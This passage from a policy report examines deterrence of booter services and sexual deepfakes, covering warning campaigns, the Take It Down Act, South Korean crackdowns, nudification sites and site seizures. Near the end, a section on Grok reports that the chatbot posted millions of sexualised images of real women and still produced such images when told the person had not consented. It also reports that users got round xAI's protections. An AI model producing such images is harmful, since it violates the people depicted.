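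The adverts appeared only in the UK, but attacks on British targets can come from anywhere. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite data from one booter showing that 48 per cent of its attacks on Dutch targets came from within the Netherlands. If the British share was similar and foreign attacks kept growing, British users must have launched substantially fewer attacks to keep the total flat. That is a large effect to expect from adverts that drew 517 clicks in their first month, although they appeared about 12,700 times and people could read the warning without clicking.

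Finally, this was one campaign in one country. Britain may simply have departed from the American trend for reasons nobody recorded.

### Trying the adverts elsewhere

Moneva and Leukfeldt tested whether the result could be repeated by studying seven advertising campaigns in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022. They used the same Cambridge decoys and a difference-in-differences analysis that compared each country with three or four others that had no campaign. Attacks rose 30 per cent during one Dutch campaign and fell 36 per cent during the Portuguese one. The other five had no statistically significant effect.

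This result is disappointing for supporters of the adverts, but it doesn't show that the adverts are useless. Attack numbers vary so much from week to week that the five inconclusive campaigns would have had to cut attacks by between 28 and 49 per cent to produce a statistically significant result. On average, the seven estimates imply a fall of about 5 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. A true effect of that size might still justify a campaign costing a few thousand pounds, but a study like this couldn't detect it.

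All the adverts in the British NCA's campaign warned about the law, whereas some in the later campaigns appealed to social disapproval, for example by asking whether readers wanted a prank to stop their friends playing games. Those messages attracted the most clicks in an earlier Dutch test, but people who click on an advert won't necessarily stop launching attacks. The Norwegian campaign ended early because Google suspended the account for allegedly breaking Google's advertising rules.

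It is too early to conclude that cheap warnings deter novices when sentencing a few operators does not. The idea is plausible because the adverts reached people as they were looking for a booter, while most users never heard about the sentences. But the British campaign coincided with home visits, and later campaigns didn't clearly reproduce its effect.

### Seventy-five thousand warnings

Police have since made warnings a much larger part of their strategy. Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* reports that in April 2026, police in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to people they had identified as booter users. They also arrested four people and took down 53 domains. The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) reports that seized databases contained more than three million user accounts. If each account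 belonged to a different person, about 1 in 40 users got a warning. The police also removed over 100 booter links from search results and planned more search adverts aimed at young people.

Unlike a search advert, a warning email to a known user arrives after the person has signed up with a booter, but it shows that the police know who they are. Like the first French piracy warning, it carries no penalty, so its effect probably depends on whether recipients expect the police to act if they carry on. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many recipients stopped.

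Booters have remained in business. *From Mirai to Gorilla*, by Weyns, Ferrero and colleagues, describes an attack network for hire that operated from autumn 2024 to summer 2025, an unusually long time. In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, which had already lost a domain in 2022. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that the service had more than 550,000 users and that its cheapest plan cost €25.

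The Cambridge researchers don't expect police to eliminate the trade. In *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a post on their group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, they write that it would be a win if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and became niche services for committed criminals. The total number of attacks is a poor measure of progress towards that goal, because a few committed customers with unlimited subscriptions could keep the total high after most teenagers had stopped.

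## Criminal penalties for making and sharing sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes, like booter attacks, cost almost nothing, and many of the people responsible are teenagers. By August 2024, nearly 227,000 people had joined a room on the messaging app Telegram where bots turned ordinary photos into fake nudes. The Korea Times (2024) reported that the first two pictures were free and each later one cost $0.49. Several countries have since increased the penalties or introduced them for the first time.

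### Who makes them, and of whom

The known victims of sexual deepfakes are mostly young women and girls. In 2024 South Korea's national support centre helped 1,807 such victims, of whom 97 per cent were female and 92 per cent were in their twenties or younger, according to *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a report for a women's foundation in the province around Seoul.

Offenders often know their victims. Japanese police reported 79 cases involving minors in the first nine months of 2025, and classmates were responsible for about half, according to a summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Images of Minors Spark Police Action in Japan* (2025). Koreans called this *jiin neungyok*, or humiliating an acquaintance, before they used the word "deepfake" for it. Other offenders want money, an audience on a porn site, or a way to blackmail someone.

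Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for a 2024 paper. About 2.2 per cent said somebody had targeted them with a sexual deepfake, and 1.8 per cent admitted targeting somebody else. Both figures may be too low, because victims don't always find out and offenders have reason to lie. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) reports another multi-country survey, in which almost a quarter of respondents said they had experienced some kind of abuse involving intimate images. Threats to share images were the most common kind, and digitally altered images were the least common.

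In the survey that Daily Citizen attributes to the child-safety organisation Thorn, one in eight young people knew a victim. This does not necessarily mean that the rate of victimisation is much higher, because one victim may have many friends. If each respondent knew 30 people well enough to hear about it, one in eight would know a victim even if only about 1 young person in 225 was one.

### Do people think it is wrong?

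People disapprove of sexual deepfakes far more than they did of file sharing. Respondents in Umbach's survey considered them harmful, whereas young Swedes in 2009 felt almost no pressure from anyone to stop copying music. In a South Korean government survey of pupils in late 2024, 75 per cent said deepfake cases in schools had made them anxious (86 per cent of girls and 63 per cent of boys). 백 and 박 conclude from the survey that teenagers know such acts are crimes and understand how much victims suffer.

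Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in Seoul, said that many arrested teenagers treated the deepfakes as entertainment to share with friends and didn't realise that they were committing a serious offence, according to Jung Min-ho (2026), in *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*. Edaily's *가짜라 피해 없다?* (2026) reported that speakers at a legal event in November 2026 urged the authorities to correct offenders' belief that a fake image harms nobody.

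Both accounts could be true. If 98 per cent of pupils accept the norm, the police mostly deal with the other 2 per cent. Teenagers who have been caught also have a reason to say they didn't know that what they did was serious. But if some of them are telling the truth, a cheap warning might deter others like them, as the British adverts about booters may have deterred people from using those services.

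Disapproval from friends might work better than disapproval from adults. 백 and 박 argue that lessons in South Korean schools have treated pupils as potential victims or offenders, and should instead treat them as bystanders who can refuse to share an image and can help the person in it. This fits Cho's account. A boy who makes a fake to amuse his friends gains nothing if they aren't amused, and their disapproval would also add to his shame.

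The norm may also still be growing. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, the technology writer Masnick (2026) says that people should shun users of nudification apps, but that the shunning "is still catching up to the technology".

### What the laws punish

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law whose criminal provisions took effect on 19 May 2025, punishes people who publish sexual deepfakes or threaten to. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it without consent and either intended harm or caused it. The image must also neither be a matter of public concern nor show something the person had willingly exposed in public. For a deepfake of a minor, prosecutors must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually.

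Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the maximum sentence for publishing a sexual deepfake is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish one carries up to 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "publish". A court might decide that someone who sends a deepfake to one friend hasn't published it, in which case the law wouldn't cover much of the sharing that happens in schools.

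The Act doesn't cover making a deepfake and keeping it, but some state laws do. In 2023, Texas made it a crime to produce a sexual deepfake of an adult, punishable by up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine.

In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. The offence came into force in February 2026, and the Act as passed set a maximum of six months in prison.

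South Korea has the widest ban of the three. Until an amendment took effect on 16 October 2024, making a sexual deepfake was a crime only if the maker meant to distribute it. The amendment removed that condition and raised the maximum prison sentence for making or distributing one from five years to seven. It also made possessing, buying or watching one a crime, with up to three years in prison.

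백 and 박 note that even this law has gaps. It doesn't cover an image that AI generates from scratch to look like a particular person, or a post that puts a victim's ordinary photo beside a stranger's sex video to suggest they are the same person. An offender who knows the law could switch to either method and do much the same harm.

A ban on creating sexual deepfakes is hard to enforce by itself, because if someone makes one and shows nobody, the victim doesn't know about it. The ban helps mainly when police search a phone for some other reason. But it also makes the rule simpler. A teenager who hears that making these images is a crime doesn't have to work out whether sharing one in a group chat counts as publication.

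### The first American prosecutions

*Fake Images and Real Victims*, by Peter Beck of the legal newsletter Court Watch, is a review of the federal cases as of July 2026, 14 months after the American law took effect. Beck counted three defendants. He thought the law had given prosecutors a useful tool against the most prolific offenders, but doubted how well it could prevent more isolated cases, such as a man making a few fakes of his former girlfriend.

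Two of the three defendants were accused of posting on a large scale. A 51-year-old man allegedly uploaded fakes of famous women to a porn site, where his page had at least 2.1 million visits. The FBI identified him by matching his profile picture to driving-licence records. A 20-year-old man allegedly posted about 113 albums showing at least 50 women, including some he said he knew. One album used graduation photos from a school yearbook.

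James Strahler, of Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, and in September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The sentence is a misleading guide to the penalty for making deepfakes, because Strahler did much more than make them. He harassed at least six women, some of them former girlfriends, with real and fake nude images. He left voicemails threatening rape, mentioned his victims' home addresses, and demanded nude photos from their mothers. He also used the faces of boys from his community to make videos of child sexual abuse. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio describes this conduct in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*.

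The defendant admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, as well as publishing digital forgeries. The forgery charge concerned adults and carried at most two years, so at least 13 years of his 15-year sentence must be for the other crimes. The same prosecutors had obtained a similar sentence without the new law. *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, describes a man who distributed real child abuse images and used AI to make more from pictures of children he had access to.

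The case is also discouraging evidence about deterrence. Local police questioned Strahler in January 2025, and he admitted sending the messages. They charged him, and a court ordered him to stay away from the woman who had reported him. He continued, and police charged him again in April. More women reported harassment before federal officers arrested him in June, when the Take It Down Act had been in force for six weeks at most. Because he was so persistent, his case is weak evidence of how a curious teenager would respond to the same law.

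News coverage could still have an announcement effect. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, explains what else Strahler did, but many people will read only the headline. Those who conclude that a deepfake alone can bring 15 years in prison will overestimate the penalty, at least until lighter sentences are reported.

### Arrests in South Korea

In August 2024, journalists and victims in South Korea exposed Telegram rooms where members shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew, often classmates. Police began a seven-month crackdown on 28 August and arrested 963 people for deepfake offences, 93 per cent of them in their teens or twenties, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 963 for Deepfake Sexual Crimes*.

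The police then ran an operation against all online sex crimes from November 2024 to October 2025, which overlapped with the first crackdown. They recorded 4,413 cases and solved 3,411, The Korea Herald reported. Deepfakes accounted for 1,553 cases, more than any other category. Of the 3,557 suspects, police held 221 in custody, or about 6 per cent.

Police arrested 1,506 people for online sex crimes in a further operation and held 87 of them in custody. The operation began in November 2025 and lasted six months, according to NewsTomato's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026). ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown*, a summary of a newspaper story, reports 419 arrests for deepfakes alone from January to July 2026.

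Many of these arrests won't lead to prison. But police have also become better at finding offenders. Telegram, which had long ignored South Korean investigators, began to cooperate. Since June 2025, the law has let officers go undercover when the victims are adults, not only when they are children, according to Zum News' *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes*.

An undercover investigation in a Telegram room led to the arrest of a serving police officer in Seoul. Jung Da-hyun (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, reports that he allegedly made more than 400 explicit fakes of people he knew and continued for over two years while serving. Edaily's *지인들 알몸 합성해 뿌린 '그놈'…잡고 보니 동대문서 경찰* (2026) adds that prosecutors had suspended a case against him for a similar offence before he joined the force. If the allegations are true, neither the earlier case nor his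 knowledge of the law as a police officer deterred him.

### What are the odds of arrest?

The probability of punishment can be estimated only roughly, because nobody knows how many people make sexual deepfakes. If 1.8 per cent of America's roughly 265 million adults have targeted somebody with one, as in Umbach's survey, that would be about 4.8 million people. Three federal defendants in 14 months would be about 1 in 1.6 million of them.

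The real risk for someone who posts a fake today is higher, because many of those 4.8 million acted before the law existed or never published anything, and because states bring their own cases. But even a risk a thousand times higher would be only 1 in 1,600.

The Telegram room's membership allows a crude estimate of the risk of arrest in South Korea. If all 227,000 members made fakes, and all 963 people arrested in the first crackdown came from that room, each member had about a 1 in 236 chance of arrest over seven months. But some members were surely abroad, only watching or using several accounts, and some of the people arrested surely used other tools. If only a fifth of the members were South Koreans who made fakes, and half of those arrested came from the room, the chance was about 1 in 94.

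Both figures are far above the 1 in 3,300 annual risk that American file sharers faced, but far below the suggested 30 per cent threshold for deterrence.

An offender is much more likely to be caught once a victim goes to the police. South Korean police solved 77 per cent of the online sex crimes they recorded in the 2024–25 operation, so having too many cases for the police to handle doesn't seem to be the main problem there. Most offenders escape because nobody reports them, often because the victim never finds out.

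People who share a sexual deepfake run a greater legal risk than people who only make one, and the risk is greatest when they share it among people who know the victim. Someone who posts fakes of strangers on a foreign site runs less risk. South Korean police sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign platforms and got answers to 58 per cent. Cho wants South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, a treaty that helps countries cooperate on cybercrime investigations. In 2023, the Council of Europe invited South Korea to join.

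### Did the South Korean crackdown reduce deepfakes?

The crackdown can seem to have succeeded or failed, depending on which official statistics you choose. In the table, the police figures come from 백 and 박, and the regulator's come from The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026).

| Year | Reports to police | Offences in police crime statistics | Deepfake sex videos sent to the media regulator |
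|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 156 | 259 | 1,913 |
| 2022 | 160 | 170 | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 180 | 168 | 7,187 |
| 2024 | 964 | 550 | 23,109 |
| 2025 | – | – | 15,808 |
| 2026, January to August | – | – | 17,378 |

Reports to police rose fivefold in 2024, the year of the scandal and the tougher law. Much of the increase came suddenly, with reports rising from 1.85 a day before the crackdown to 12.66 a day soon after it began, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*. This was probably because victims who had kept quiet, or who had only just searched for their own faces, came forward, since a police crackdown would not make offenders seven times as active.

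Reports can therefore rise while offending falls. Suppose there were 10,000 offences in 2023 and victims reported 1.8 per cent of them, which would produce the 180 reports police actually received. If offences then fell to 7,000 but victims reported 14 per cent of them, police would receive 980 reports, close to the 964 they received in 2024.

Daily reports of sexual deepfakes in South Korea fell from 17.57 in the second week of September 2024 to 2.86 in late October, which The Korea Times (2024) presented as a fall since the crackdown. Fear of punishment may well have stopped some people, but we would expect a similar fall without it as the backlog of old cases ran out and news coverage declined. The late October figure was also still higher than the 1.85 reports a day before the scandal.

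The regulator's figures are a little more informative, because they count videos rather than victims' complaints. The count followed the pattern that pessimists predict. It fell by 32 per cent in 2025, the first full year of the new penalties, then rose in 2026 to about 2,170 a month, 65 per cent above the 2025 average and 13 per cent above the 2024 average.

But enforcement seems to have weakened. Police arrested about 138 deepfake suspects a month during the seven-month crackdown and only about 60 a month in the first seven months of 2026. The recovery may therefore be a result of weaker enforcement, as with booters, rather than a sign that enforcement doesn't work. AI video tools also improved greatly over these years, which would have increased the number of videos whatever the police did. The count also depends on how hard people look, misses private chats, and may include many copies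 of one video.

None of these figures isolates a deterrent effect, because there is no comparison with a similar country that kept its old law. Umbach and her colleagues found that people in countries with specific laws still reported offending, and took this as a sign that the laws were inadequate to deter it. But a law can deter some people without stopping everyone, and the survey couldn't show how many would have made deepfakes without the laws.

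American states offer a better opportunity for study because they passed their laws on sexual deepfakes at different dates. Researchers could apply difference-in-differences to visits to nudification sites. Such a study would need data that don't depend on police records. Some police forces can't even supply those records easily. When asked how many deepfake offences minors had committed in Northern Ireland in 2024 and 2025, the police replied that finding out would exceed the legal cost limit for such requests (PSNI's *Offences by Minors Involving Deepfake Content (2024–2025)*).

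### When the offender is a child

South Korean police arrested 573 people for deepfake offences between January and November 2024, and 463 of them were teenagers or younger, including 94 aged 10 to 13, according to The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*. South Korea doesn't prosecute children under 14, and older minors usually go through a juvenile system that aims to reform them. A seven-year maximum sentence is therefore nearly irrelevant to many of the people who commit this crime.

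The severity of penalties may matter less for deterring teenagers than it seems, since offending in Florida hardly fell at the age when adult penalties begin. Teenagers may be more afraid of the police examining their phone, their parents finding out, or their school taking action.

Schools can also act faster than courts. In May 2026, a high-school student in South Chungcheong province allegedly made and shared sexual deepfakes of three classmates. By late July, police had referred the case to prosecutors without detaining the student, and the school's violence committee had reportedly ordered the student to transfer to another school (The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content*). A transfer also means the victims no longer have to see the offender at school.

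School punishments work only if teachers use them consistently, and nobody seems to count how often they do. A school worried about its reputation may prefer to keep a case quiet. 백 and 박 list cover-ups, gossip and support for the offender among the further harms victims suffer at school.

In the United States, cases in schools led to the federal law. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) describes how classmates used nudification tools on two high-school students in October 2023, and how the girls' families later asked Congress to act. But the three people federal prosecutors had charged under the law by July 2026 were all adults, aged 20, 37 and 51.

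Prosecutors have good reasons to hesitate before charging a 14-year-old. The Act excludes material that breaks certain child-exploitation laws, and those laws can bring much longer sentences. Legislators wrote them for adults who abuse children, and they are a poor fit for a boy who uses an app to make a sexual deepfake from a classmate's photo. If police see only a choice between a ruinous charge and doing nothing, they may do nothing. A small, reliable penalty would probably deter more teenagers.

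### Free speech and proportion

Miers, a law professor, accepts that sexual images made or shared without consent do serious harm, mostly to women, but calls the Take It Down Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Much of the criticism concerns its requirement that platforms remove reported images within 48 hours, which people could abuse to get lawful material taken down. Senator Cory Booker briefly held up the bill over concerns that its wording was vague and its criminal penalties might reach too far, but he changed his mind under public pressure.

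Supporters reply that free-speech law has always had exceptions. *Memorandum TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the Supreme Court already allows bans on obscenity, child abuse images and speech that is part of a crime, and argues that sexual deepfakes have "little, if any, expressive value". The offence is also considerably narrower because it requires harm, a lack of consent and an image that isn't a matter of public concern. A cartoonist who draws a naked president therefore has a strong defence that isn't available to somebody who posts a fake of a colleague.

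Bans on possession are harder to defend in the United States. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects a person who keeps AI-generated child abuse images at home, if the images don't depict a real child. The defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing such material. The ruling doesn't protect deepfakes of real children, and it leaves open whether a state could punish someone for privately keeping a deepfake of a real adult. But it suggests an American version of the South Korean law would face a serious challenge.

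South Korea's ban on watching sexual deepfakes also raises a question of proportion, because it can apply both to a boy who opens a link in a group chat and to a man who pays for access to hundreds of videos, though judges can sentence them very differently. The argument for the ban is that viewers do much of the harm. In a South Korean training guide, a victim whose former partner had secretly filmed her said the worst part was that whenever she began to recover, someone would write to ask whether the video showed her. People who share fakes to impress an audience would also have less reason to do so if the audience were afraid to look.

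Far more people view sexual deepfakes than make them. If police can reach only a few hundred people a year in a room of 227,000, most viewers will learn that the threat of punishment is empty, which is the kind of bluff Kleiman advised against. Concentrating on people who pay for fakes or pass them on would be more credible. In one case near Seoul, police arrested two people who ran a Telegram channel selling sexual deepfakes and booked 24 of its customers.

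## Action against nudification apps, deepfake sites and their operators

Police catch few of the people who make sexual deepfakes. Far fewer people run nudification apps, which sell the means of making deepfakes, or deepfake sites, which display existing ones, than make deepfakes themselves. These services must be easy for customers to find, so they are easy for investigators to find too.

### How nudification sites make money

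The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the fullest count, found 181 websites where users could upload a photo of a real person and get back a sexual image or video. Together the sites had about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, though this figure probably counts people once for each site they visited.

The Institute's count includes visitors who did not want nudes, because it covers face-swapping, clothes-changing and general image-editing tools that lacked safeguards. The ten busiest sites in its count had about 54 million visits a month. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 10 million visits in October 2025 to ten of the top nudification sites it tracks, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. The Institute's broader definition probably explains much of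 the gap.

Most of the sites give new users one to five free pictures, then charge 10 to 50 cents per picture. Regular customers can buy 500 credits for $9.99 or pay about $200 for a year of unlimited use.

Total revenue is harder to establish. One site says it has paid more than $2.6 million to affiliates, people who earn a commission for sending it customers. Its top commission is 40 per cent, so if the claim is true, affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. The commissions also give many people besides the owners a reason to promote the trade.

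### What the sites depend on

A few ordinary technology companies keep most of the sites running. Cloudflare carried traffic for 104 of the 181 sites, and Namecheap had registered 65 of the web addresses. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* found that customers could log in with a Google account on 53 of the 85 sites it examined. The Institute says there is no suggestion that the infrastructure companies know how these customers use their services.

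Many of the sites also seem to share owners. When the Institute looked closely at 28 of the busier ones, it found at least 12 groups of sites with matching browser icons, which suggests that one operator runs each group. The operators are hard to find. Four-fifths of the addresses had hidden registration details, and one of the busiest sites had company registrations in England and Belize and terms of service governed by Estonian law.

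Cloudflare could disrupt more than half the trade at once by dropping all 104 sites. But the owners use standard software that they can quickly move to another provider, so the Institute thinks lasting disruption would require several companies to act together.

Payment companies have less control over nudification sites than they had over the booter vDOS, whose PayPal customers mostly didn't take the trouble to switch to Bitcoin. Some nudification sites now show customers an ordinary card form and then convert the payment to cryptocurrency, so customers don't have to handle it themselves. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Stars, a currency that Telegram users can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. One site recruited people to take payments through their personal Venmo or Cash App accounts, and advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

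### Adverts and app stores

San Francisco sued 16 nudification sites in 2024. In June 2025, Meta sued the company behind the CrushAI app to stop it advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Indicator still found at least 9,156 adverts for 11 nudification tools on Meta's platforms that autumn, and more than 25,000 over the year. Meta might have carried even more without the lawsuit, but suing one advertiser didn't stop others from advertising.

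Removing every advert might not reduce traffic much. Display adverts brought the ten busiest sites only 2.7 per cent of their visits, and social media 3.6 per cent. Half the visits came from people who went directly to the site, and a quarter from unpaid search results. These figures probably understate the importance of adverts, because someone who discovers a site through an advert may go to it directly next time. An advert may also be what leads a curious teenager who has never heard of such a site to visit one.

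Apple and Google seem to have had more success with their app stores. In March 2026 the Institute easily found nudification apps in both stores, although both companies prohibit them. By June the same searches found none. The apps may have returned under less obvious names, and the Institute didn't measure how many people moved to websites.

### Closing the deepfake sites

MrDeepfakes was the best-known deepfake site. It hosted 43,000 sexual videos depicting 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). It shut down on 6 May 2025, when it had more than 650,000 users. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) quotes the site's explanation that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that data loss made it impossible to continue.

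The site didn't name the provider, so we don't know whether the company objected to the videos, feared legal trouble or had another reason. Journalists from three news organisations had been investigating the site, and Congress had just passed the Take It Down Act. A single supplier shut the site down, which no court had done. The lost data also made this closure harder to reverse than the raid on kino.to, which left nearly all the pirated films online.

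There seem to be no published figures on where the users went. Visits to the nudification sites that Indicator tracked rose slightly between April and October 2025, so the closure doesn't seem to have reduced demand for nudification tools. But people who watch celebrity videos in a gallery may not be the same people who use an app to undress a classmate.

In June 2026 the US government seized two more sites, CFake and SOCFake, in what prosecutors called the first domain seizure under the Take It Down Act. The Act lets authorities confiscate property used to violate it, including web addresses. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that French investigators found about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, and that the site had 4 million views a month.

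The case also shows how police can reach an operator abroad. Italian police alerted American authorities and shared evidence with France under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. French police then arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice, whom they accuse of helping to run CFake. If the experience with booters is a guide, the arrest may matter more than the seizure, because an operator who remains free can buy a new web address.

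In September, Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 sites with sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people. His office believes it was the largest seizure of such sites in history. That may be true by number of sites, but CFake alone had depicted more than ten times as many people. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that the sites' users and operators are under investigation. Bragg said his office could act against any site that people can open in Manhattan. That gives prosecutors very wide jurisdiction in principle, but they would still need foreign police to arrest anyone abroad.

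Nobody seems to have published traffic figures for the months after either seizure. Viewers of pirated video in Germany found replacement sites within weeks, and booter attacks recovered in about six weeks. A deepfake gallery should take longer to replace if its owner has no backup, because users would have to upload the collection again. But CFake's images could reappear quickly if somebody else kept a copy.

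Search engines can keep listing a site's pages after the authorities seize it. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in sexual deepfakes or associated them with such deepfakes. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from sites that had gone offline, for example after a seizure. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop all results for a site as soon as the authorities seize it.

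They also found 22 members on what they call gateway sites, which put a nudification tool next to a woman's biography or official portrait. These pages invite visitors to make a fake but don't display one, so a law against publishing deepfakes might not cover them. Closing galleries could therefore encourage operators to build gateways instead.

### Grok

The largest known outbreak of sexual deepfakes came from a mainstream company. In late 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into its social network X, gained a photo-editing feature. Anyone on X could reply to a woman's photo and tell Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly, often where she would see it.

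Use of the feature rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted 4.4 million images, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. Conger and colleagues used AI to classify 525,000 of them, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days. Its broader category included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. In a random sample of 20,000 images, it found 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. From sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 18,500 and 27,500. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026)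 describes these as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That is too strong, because 23,000 is an estimate rather than a minimum, and some of the images might not meet the legal definition.

X first responded by restricting image generation by Grok's X account to paying users on 8 January, and the number of images fell significantly. A week later it said the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits also didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could make sexual images in private.

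The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 requests on X to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November 2025 and the end of March 2026. Most came in the two weeks or so up to 11 January, or roughly 15,000 a day. By March there were about 500 a day, and Grok seemed to have stopped fulfilling them. Requests would have fallen somewhat without any restrictions, as people lost interest. But people who kept asking mostly got nothing because of the company's restrictions.

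So public output fell sharply within days. Total output may have fallen much less, but nobody outside xAI can count what people make in the app. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings by Reuters that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said the person shown hadn't consented. xAI says its image tool has "rigorous protections", and in July 2026 it began suing users it accuses of getting round them.

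Regulators may have helped bring about the change, although none had imposed a penalty. Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Governments in India, Malaysia and the US were also investigating, and AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that several countries banned Grok. We can't tell which of these pressures worked, but X behaved more like Megaupload's frightened rivals than like file sharers.

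The formal process has been much slower. In mid-October, nine months after opening its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom moved on to deciding whether X had broken the law. The European Commission is investigating too. Vergnolle argues that if regulators can't enforce the rules in a case involving sexual images of children, they have little chance with more contested content.

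Some users may also have adapted. Cole describes how slightly altered pictures have spread on X that give a woman more revealing clothes or a different body without undressing her completely. Rules that depend on nudity don't cover many of these pictures.

### Banning the tools

A ban on nudification tools can be enforced without catching the person who makes a picture. Minnesota passed the first such ban in the US in May 2026, with only one legislator opposed. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the law forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part not visible in the original. Penalties can reach $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue.

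The Minnesota law is a very strong deterrent for a company within reach of the state's courts. A nudification site earns at most about 50 cents from a typical picture, so even a one-in-a-million chance per picture of a $500,000 penalty would cancel the income. A company hidden in Belize may reasonably think its risk is zero. The law therefore threatens businesses like xAI far more than sites whose only product is nudes.

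xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricts free speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after it passed and hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The judge didn't consider whether the law was constitutional. On 2 October an appeals court put the ban on hold while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it tells us little about who will win.

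The ban was in force for two months, too short a time to learn much about its effect even if someone had measured it.

Masnick calls the Minnesota law "ridiculously overbroad". He compares it with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020 because it was narrow. The older law applied only to people who shared an image intentionally and without consent, and it had seven exemptions, including ones for medicine, journalism and science. The new ban isn't limited to images of children, although the state defends it partly by pointing to child abuse images.

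An exception for consent would make the ban easier to defend in court but harder to enforce. A website's operator can't tell whether the woman in a photo agreed, and could just ask users to tick a box. Some promotional articles already recommend tools that undress women, then tell readers to use only their own pictures or those of people who have given permission. A workable exception would need proof, such as a live check that the user's face matches the one in the photo. That would protect adults who alter pictures of themselves, but not a satirist who uses a politician's photo.

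The EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to also cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. They point out that the EU's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, but most of the harm they found was on small sites, often based abroad.

In the UK, ministers promised in January 2026 to outlaw nudification tools through the bill that later became the Crime and Policing Act. Poor compliance with an existing rule suggests that a ban will need active enforcement. Since July 2025, the UK has required pornographic sites to check that users are adults. Of the 163 nudification sites that the Institute could open from the UK in April 2026, only two checked users' ages. Another 61 only had users click "yes" if they were 18, and the remaining 100 didn't ask about age at all.

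Britain could get round uncooperative operators by ordering internet providers to block the sites, as courts have done with pirate sites.

### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

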